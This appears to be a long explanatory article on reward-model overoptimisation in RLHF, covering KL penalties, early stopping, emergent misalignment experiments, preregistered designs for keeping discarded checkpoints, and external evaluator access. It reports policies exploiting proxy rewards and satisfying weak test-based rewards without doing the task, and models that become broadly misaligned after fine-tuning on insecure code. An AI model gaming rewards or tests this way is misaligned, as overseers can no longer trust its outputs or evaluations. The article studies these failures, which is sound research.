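Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies postponed the fall. In their reinforcement learning runs, a hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while b got steadily smaller as the proxy grew. A small change in b can have a large effect. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.14, the gold score peaks at 41 nats with a gain of 0.90. If b falls to 0.12, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 1.24. (These values are invented, and the gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.)

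More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the original set didn't. The paper gives no formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

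Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between its proxy and gold scores. This suggests that larger policies were no better at exploiting the proxy. The researchers doubt that this will always be true, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that their formulas might fail for models that could.

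A developer can also retrain the reward model while the policy is training. Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies with a reward model that they retrained 19 times, using labels that included comparisons of the policy's latest output. They trained other policies with a reward model trained only on labels for the original model's text. Both methods used 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred the summaries from the policy with the retrained reward model for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. Retraining made no clear difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style.

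Refreshing the reward model mostly improved accuracy, since the policy with the older reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. All these policies also had the KL penalty, so the comparison can't show whether a refreshed reward model would prevent gibberish by itself. The policy with the refreshed reward model was the one that copied whole sentences, because its new labels came from people who approved of copying.

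Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of repeated rounds, each with a new reward model. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds that together cover a distance d give a gold score of

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

On these assumptions, two rounds would double both the distance the policy could go before the gold score peaked and the gain at the peak. Refreshing would not reduce the part of the overestimate that comes from noise, because that part affects a and not b. The authors say that this prediction must fail for some large number of rounds, and they left it to others to test how well the assumptions hold.

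### Runs that other teams have published

Researchers outside the companies that sell chatbots have more freedom to publish runs that went badly. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia, an open family of language models. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds and the same learning rate throughout, whereas the original project had searched for good settings separately at each stage of training. The team says it included failure cases for analysis, and it released its code, checkpoints and training records.

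This design removes much of the selection that a search over settings allows. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones more often as the models got larger, and the two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Good average results in RLHF therefore don't depend on picking the best of many learning rates at every stage. But the policies started from fluent models and were trained with a KL penalty, so the project tests the effect of reduced selection only with those safeguards in place.

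Four seeds are also too few to rule out a fairly common failure. If a quarter of runs collapsed, there would still be about a 32% chance that none of four independent runs did. A win rate is an average, so a model could score well and still produce some gibberish.

Huang and colleagues also found causes of bad output that have little to do with rewards. Many programmers use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space in the training data. The software then ignores the end marker during training, and the model often runs past the end of its summary. A reviewer might mistake this for collapse caused by the reward model. The researchers also turned off dropout, a common training feature that randomly switches off parts of a network, because it makes token probabilities vary from one calculation to the next, which makes the KL penalty unreliable. A developer can therefore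 have a KL penalty in the code that isn't working properly, and may fix the bug only after reading strange samples.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, even when the training formula ties the policy to a reference model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the policy directly on human comparisons, using a formula that contains the reference model and a coefficient β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs of such policies, and found that the win rate followed the same formula that Gao's team had used for reinforcement learning. That formula fitted much better than a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about as well, so the precise shape is uncertain.

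Some recent recipes for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, leave out the KL penalty. Coherent answers from these models would be weak evidence that RLHF doesn't need the penalty, because much of their training uses a different kind of reward. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code on tests. Gibberish almost never passes such a check, whereas a reward model may give it a high score by mistake, so there is less for the penalty to prevent.

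A rule that checks only the final answer ignores how readable the reasoning is, so the reasoning could become hard to follow without losing any reward. A policy can also satisfy a weak rule without doing the task, as Wen and colleagues found when their reward for programs depended on only the two simplest tests. Training without a KL penalty would be better evidence about RLHF if the reward came from a model of human preferences, as it did in the 2022 experiments.

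### Early stopping after training on harmful data

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, May 2026) gives the clearest recent demonstration that an earlier checkpoint can lack a fault that a later one has. The paper concerns emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws. This was supervised training on deliberately harmful data, without a reward model or human comparisons, so it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong.

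For every model, they also trained a version on secure code, to control for the damage that any fine-tuning can do. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored how well aligned the completions were. A model counted as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. With two random seeds per model, seven combinations of model and seed met this criterion, and only two models met it with both seeds.

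The researchers saved checkpoints throughout training and, in each run, looked for the last one that was not significantly misaligned. In five of the seven cases, that checkpoint had learned at least 90% of what the model would learn about writing insecure code. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the task with one seed and all of it with the other.

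These figures probably overstate the benefit of early stopping somewhat, because the researchers picked the checkpoints using the same test they reported. A checkpoint can pass by luck, and a difference too small to be statistically significant may still be real. When they tried adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code. The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version, although a reviewer who used ordinary prompts would have approved it.

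Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before it develops the fault. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average less than 40% of the way through learning the task. No run had a checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task and was still aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless advice is too close to what the test measures. The copied summaries from 2019 pose a similar problem for early stopping in RLHF. The labels rewarded copying, so stopping sooner would have reduced both the copying and the improvement.

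A model misaligned in this way usually writes fluent text, so the study provides little evidence about gibberish. It does show that a model's behaviour can differ greatly between checkpoints, even within a run of 40 steps.

### Which safeguards have experimental support

Of these safeguards, the KL penalty has the most direct evidence that it prevents gibberish. One team removed it and published the results, and another varied its strength and had people judge the summaries. OpenAI's sign-flip bug also supports this, because the text stayed fluent while training pursued a reversed reward. This evidence is good, but it comes from small models and short texts. It is still unclear whether the penalty does anything that stopping training early would not, and the best experiment on that question found no benefit in the gold score.

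Strong evidence supports early stopping as a way to avoid overoptimisation, since the gold score in the 2022 runs without a penalty rose well before it fell. Similar evidence supports using larger reward models and more comparisons. All of this evidence is about average quality as measured by another model. These methods probably also reduce gibberish, but the published curves don't establish that.

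The evidence for refreshing reward models is weaker. One comparison with human labels found a benefit for summaries but not for stories, and the formula for repeated rounds is an extrapolation.

The case for the pretrained starting point rests mainly on reasoning. An experiment without it would have to train a policy from random text, which nobody would expect to work, and the KL penalty would be measured against nonsense. Pretraining is therefore necessary for coherent output but not sufficient, because the 2019 policies started from a fluent model and still ended up producing gibberish.

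The closest thing to a direct test of human checkpoint selection is the work by Wang and colleagues, who reported results with and without their limit on incoherent answers. But a language model applied that limit, and the team had trained the policies to misbehave. No developer appears to have published results from an ordinary series of RLHF runs including the rejected checkpoints.

Companies rarely disclose the strength of the KL penalty, the length of training or the number of discarded runs for their current models, so people who explain why a particular commercial chatbot is coherent usually lack this evidence. Experiments show that several safeguards can work, but anyone who credits one of them for a given product's clean output is mostly inferring this from the output itself.

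## Designing a test that keeps the discarded runs

A developer could find out how much its reviewers and its KL penalty each contribute by training a planned series of policies, keeping all of them, and having people score the outputs before anyone discards anything. The order matters because a developer who has already seen the results can adjust almost any later decision to fit them.

### Definitions and the registered plan

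The developer starts by writing down what counts as a failure. The earlier definition of degenerate text is sufficient, provided raters see enough outputs from unrelated prompts to recognise a recurring theme. The developer also decides what share of degenerate outputs, for example 5%, makes a whole checkpoint degenerate.

The rule suggested earlier for sycophantic answers also works for adversarial text. The policy's answer counts as adversarial if the reward model prefers it to the reference model's answer to the same prompt but informed readers don't. Reward models also misjudge ordinary text, so the developer needs to know how often they disagree with informed readers in the same way about two answers from the reference model.

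Next the developer registers the plan by depositing a dated copy where nobody can edit it. The plan lists every run's seed, settings and training length, and the conditions under which a run may stop early. Some small machine-learning projects already work this way. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during pretraining, committed its measures and thresholds to version control before the data existed, named its replication seeds before training with them, and kept the files from failed builds. Besides pass and fail, it had a third verdict, unscoreable, for predictions whose measuring instrument failed its own check. An RLHF test could use the same verdict for checkpoints on which the raters disagree too much.

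The plan also has to cover failed runs. The developer can repeat a run with the same seed if a machine breaks down, but a run in which the policy collapses stays in the results. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) registered rules for failed runs, for adding seeds and for amending the plan.

The test needs a rule for adding seeds, because without one a developer could keep training until the result looks good. When there is no real effect, someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result will still report an effect about 14% of the time. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of reusing batches of training data, went from three seeds to eight under a registered rule. It reports that its main result had been read at three seeds, and other results when 106 of the 144 runs were complete.

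### Training, blind scoring and review

The developer then trains every policy to its planned length and saves checkpoints at fixed intervals, perhaps ten per run. Nobody may stop a run because its samples look bad, since that would itself be human review. One checkpoint per run is not enough. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which tried to reproduce a published model's results, found a preregistered effect that did not hold on other checkpoints.

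Raters who don't know the settings score outputs from all the checkpoints in shuffled order. The developer can mix in ordinary text and known gibberish to measure how often the raters make mistakes. With 50 runs, ten checkpoints per run and 100 outputs per checkpoint, the raters have 50,000 texts to read, which takes about 280 hours at 20 seconds each.

A language model could do a first pass, but people should check a random share of its verdicts. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a judge model that graded the same 100 replies four times and marked 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. A judge model also gave a score of 0.97 to a training example whose source passage had collapsed into one repeated letter, because the answer had copied the only readable part. The team also read 41 passages that one of its filter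 rules had rejected and found 37 usable.

The usual reviewers get the checkpoints only after the scoring is done, with their usual number of samples and amount of time. They don't see the raters' scores, and they record a decision and a reason for each checkpoint. Comparing the checkpoints before and after this review gives the developer q, d and f from the earlier calculation. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, which would make d too high.

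### Crossing the KL penalty with the reviewer

To separate the effects of the two safeguards, the developer trains half the runs with its usual KL penalty and the other half with β set to zero, keeping the seeds and everything else the same. It then takes two checkpoints from each run, one at a step fixed in the plan and one that a reviewer chooses. The reviewer has to choose a checkpoint from every run, even if none looks usable, so that both columns of the table cover the same runs. The figures are invented and show the share of runs whose selected checkpoint is degenerate.

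| | Fixed step | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 40% | 8% |
| KL penalty | 5% | 1% |

At the fixed step, the penalty lowers the rate by 35 points. Without the penalty, the reviewer lowers the rate by 32 points. People who see only released models see only the right-hand column, where the penalty appears to lower the rate by 7 points.

The reviewer lowers the rate by 32 points without the penalty but only 4 with it, so the interaction between the two safeguards is 28 points. Measured in ratios, they don't interact, since the reviewer cuts the rate to a fifth in both rows and the penalty cuts it to an eighth in both columns. That pattern would fit two safeguards that catch failures independently. If the bottom-right figure were 5%, the reviewer would add nothing to the penalty, perhaps because reviewers miss the remaining failures. The developer should therefore state in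 the plan whether it will measure the interaction in points or in ratios.

The choice of fixed step also affects the result. Policies without a penalty drift further as training continues, so the penalty could look useless at an early step and indispensable at a late one. The developer has scored every checkpoint, so it can report the results at each one.

### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on the two failure rates that the developer wants to tell apart. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

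n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Telling 40% from 5% takes about 19 runs per arm, and telling 10% from 5% takes about 430. An exact test, which is safer when failures are few, raises the first figure to about 25.

A developer that had kept only the reviewers' choices would need about 134 runs per arm to tell 8% from 1%. Keeping the scored but unreviewed checkpoints therefore reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about seven. Detecting the 28-point interaction takes about 26 runs per arm, if the reviewer never picks a degenerate checkpoint from a run whose fixed-step checkpoint is sound.

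Reading more outputs can't make up for too few runs. Ten thousand samples from one policy show precisely how that policy behaves but reveal little about how a run with another seed would turn out. With four runs per arm, a two-sided exact test gives a significant result only if all four runs fail in one arm and none fail in the other.

### Cost and smaller models

The test is affordable for a small model. Kumaresan and colleagues used about $4,765 of computing for 149 hours on eight H100 processors, or about $4 per processor-hour, and their final fine-tuning run took nine hours on one H100. If an RLHF run on a model of that size took ten times as long, 50 runs would cost about $18,000. The whole Agaram project, which produced two models, used about $13,900. The 860 runs needed to tell 10% from 5% would cost about $310,000. Storage is a minor expense, since 500 checkpoints of a model with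 2.5 billion parameters take up about 2.5 terabytes.

No company is likely to train its largest model 50 times for an experiment, so smaller models would have to stand in for it. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation, which gives some support for using smaller models, although they doubted that the finding would always hold.

Short runs can mislead too. When Kumaresan and colleagues compared designs for models with about 91 million parameters, an alternative design matched the standard one after 25,000 steps but was clearly worse after 75,000. A small model should therefore train until its KL divergence from its reference model is at least as large as the large model's would be.

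For its largest models, a developer can still record which of its regular runs it discards. This takes few extra resources, but it can't separate the effects of the safeguards as an experiment can, because the developer changes several settings from one run to the next.

### How the Agaram team chose a checkpoint

Agaram 2.5B, which Kumaresan and colleagues finished in October 2026, is an example of how a team can disclose its checkpoint selection. It is not evidence about RLHF, because the team trained the chat model entirely by supervised fine-tuning. They considered training on preferences but did not, so there was no reward model to exploit.

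The team fixed its selection rule before the pilot runs. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to translate nearly as well as an earlier preview model, call tools at least as accurately, and make no errors on two sets of test questions, one about its own identity and one about users in crisis. The team would then choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score.

No checkpoint was eligible for release under the original rule. From step 700 onwards, the checkpoints in the comparison failed only one item, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The team waived that item and selected step 700. The report prints the chat scores and failed checks of ten checkpoints, so a reader who rejects the waiver can see that none of them qualified. The ten include the checkpoint at step 200, which had the best chat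 score but failed both sets of questions.

A second rule required a judge model to clearly prefer the new model to both of two earlier ones, on prompts that no model had seen before. The judge clearly preferred step 700 to one of them, the preview model, but not to the other. The first author chose step 700 for release anyway. The report lists this decision and the waiver among five departures from the team's plans. It also gives the scores of four checkpoints from an abandoned round of training, none of which had passed.

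The published figures also show a choice that is missing from that list. The team tried its final recipe with two seeds, which scored 36.7 and 42.7 on chat, and the released model continues the higher-scoring run. But nobody rated the released model's replies by hand at scale, so the case is little help in judging what human reviewers catch.

### What a developer could publish without its weights

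A company that keeps its models private could still publish a short discard record.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Runs started, completed and stopped early | How many attempts lie behind each release |
| Checkpoints saved, read by a person, and discarded | How much of the selection involved reading |
| The main reason for each discard | How often gibberish was the problem |
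| 100 random outputs from each rejected checkpoint | Whether the stated reasons are accurate |

The reasons for discards matter because, as calculated earlier, the number discarded for gibberish is more informative than the total. Developers would need common categories for these reasons, such as gibberish, flattery, unsafe behaviour, low test scores and technical failure. They should also set the prompts and sampling method before training, so that nobody can pick the best-looking samples from a bad checkpoint.

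Even with a registered plan, outsiders would still have to trust the counts. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that registration commits researchers to a plan but doesn't tie the reported numbers to an actual run. They propose software that monitors each run and sends a signed record to an independent service when the run ends, even if it failed. The sealed records show how many runs took place and how many the researchers kept, while the training data stays private. They acknowledge that a developer could still hide a run by doing it without the software.

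### Proposals and commitments so far

The main existing proposals and commitments don't clearly cover discarded checkpoints. Casper and colleagues list what companies should disclose about RLHF, including how they chose human evaluators, how they fitted and tested the reward model, how the policy performed in evaluations, and which failures they expect. The list doesn't include the number of runs or what happened to the rejected checkpoints, so a company could complete it by describing only the policy it released.

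System cards also concentrate on the released model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists kinds of failure that the GPT-6.2 system cards cover, such as getting around restrictions and misleading users, but the list doesn't mention discarded checkpoints. According to the same post, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify training. The company therefore already collects some of the information a discard record would need.

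Outside testers have sometimes had access to earlier checkpoints. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. But the developer decides which checkpoints to share, and would have little reason to choose one that writes gibberish for a test of biological knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outside evaluations often covered only the final checkpoint.

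The law has not settled what outside reviewers may see, so access to discarded checkpoints depends largely on voluntary agreements. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

The most promising of these agreements involve embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI announced its first four agreements that November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may sample "relevant checkpoints"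 from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research gets selected training checkpoints and records of interventions in training.

These terms come closer to providing a record of discards than anything else here. METR could find bad checkpoints within the one run it studies, but it couldn't learn how many other runs had failed. The intervention records might show when staff stopped or restarted training. The terms don't guarantee either group a complete list of discards, and both groups are looking for misaligned behaviour, not gibberish.

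Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Anthropic has promised its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That access could include discarded checkpoints if the company keeps them, but evaluators would need time to examine them. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubted that METR's team of six could keep up with the volume of internal documents. A short record of what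 was discarded would help such a team choose which checkpoints to examine.

### Secrecy and misuse

Companies may object that a discard record would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could infer something about a company's budget from the number of runs, and could learn which methods don't work from the reasons for discards. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because of such worries. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

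A company can reduce the risk by publishing rounded counts and broad reasons without its settings. It could also show the full record to an evaluator who publishes only the conclusions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Some conflict remains. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

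The samples are the main misuse concern in a discard record. Gibberish is harmless, but a rejected checkpoint may also have produced dangerous instructions or, like the policy with the reversed reward, sexually explicit text. Casper and colleagues accept that publishing some training details could help people misuse the technology, but reply that companies can often describe safety measures without giving details that others could copy, and can show the rest to auditors in private. The developer could withhold dangerous samples and state how many it withheld from each checkpoint, so that readers wouldn't mistake the published samples for a random selection.
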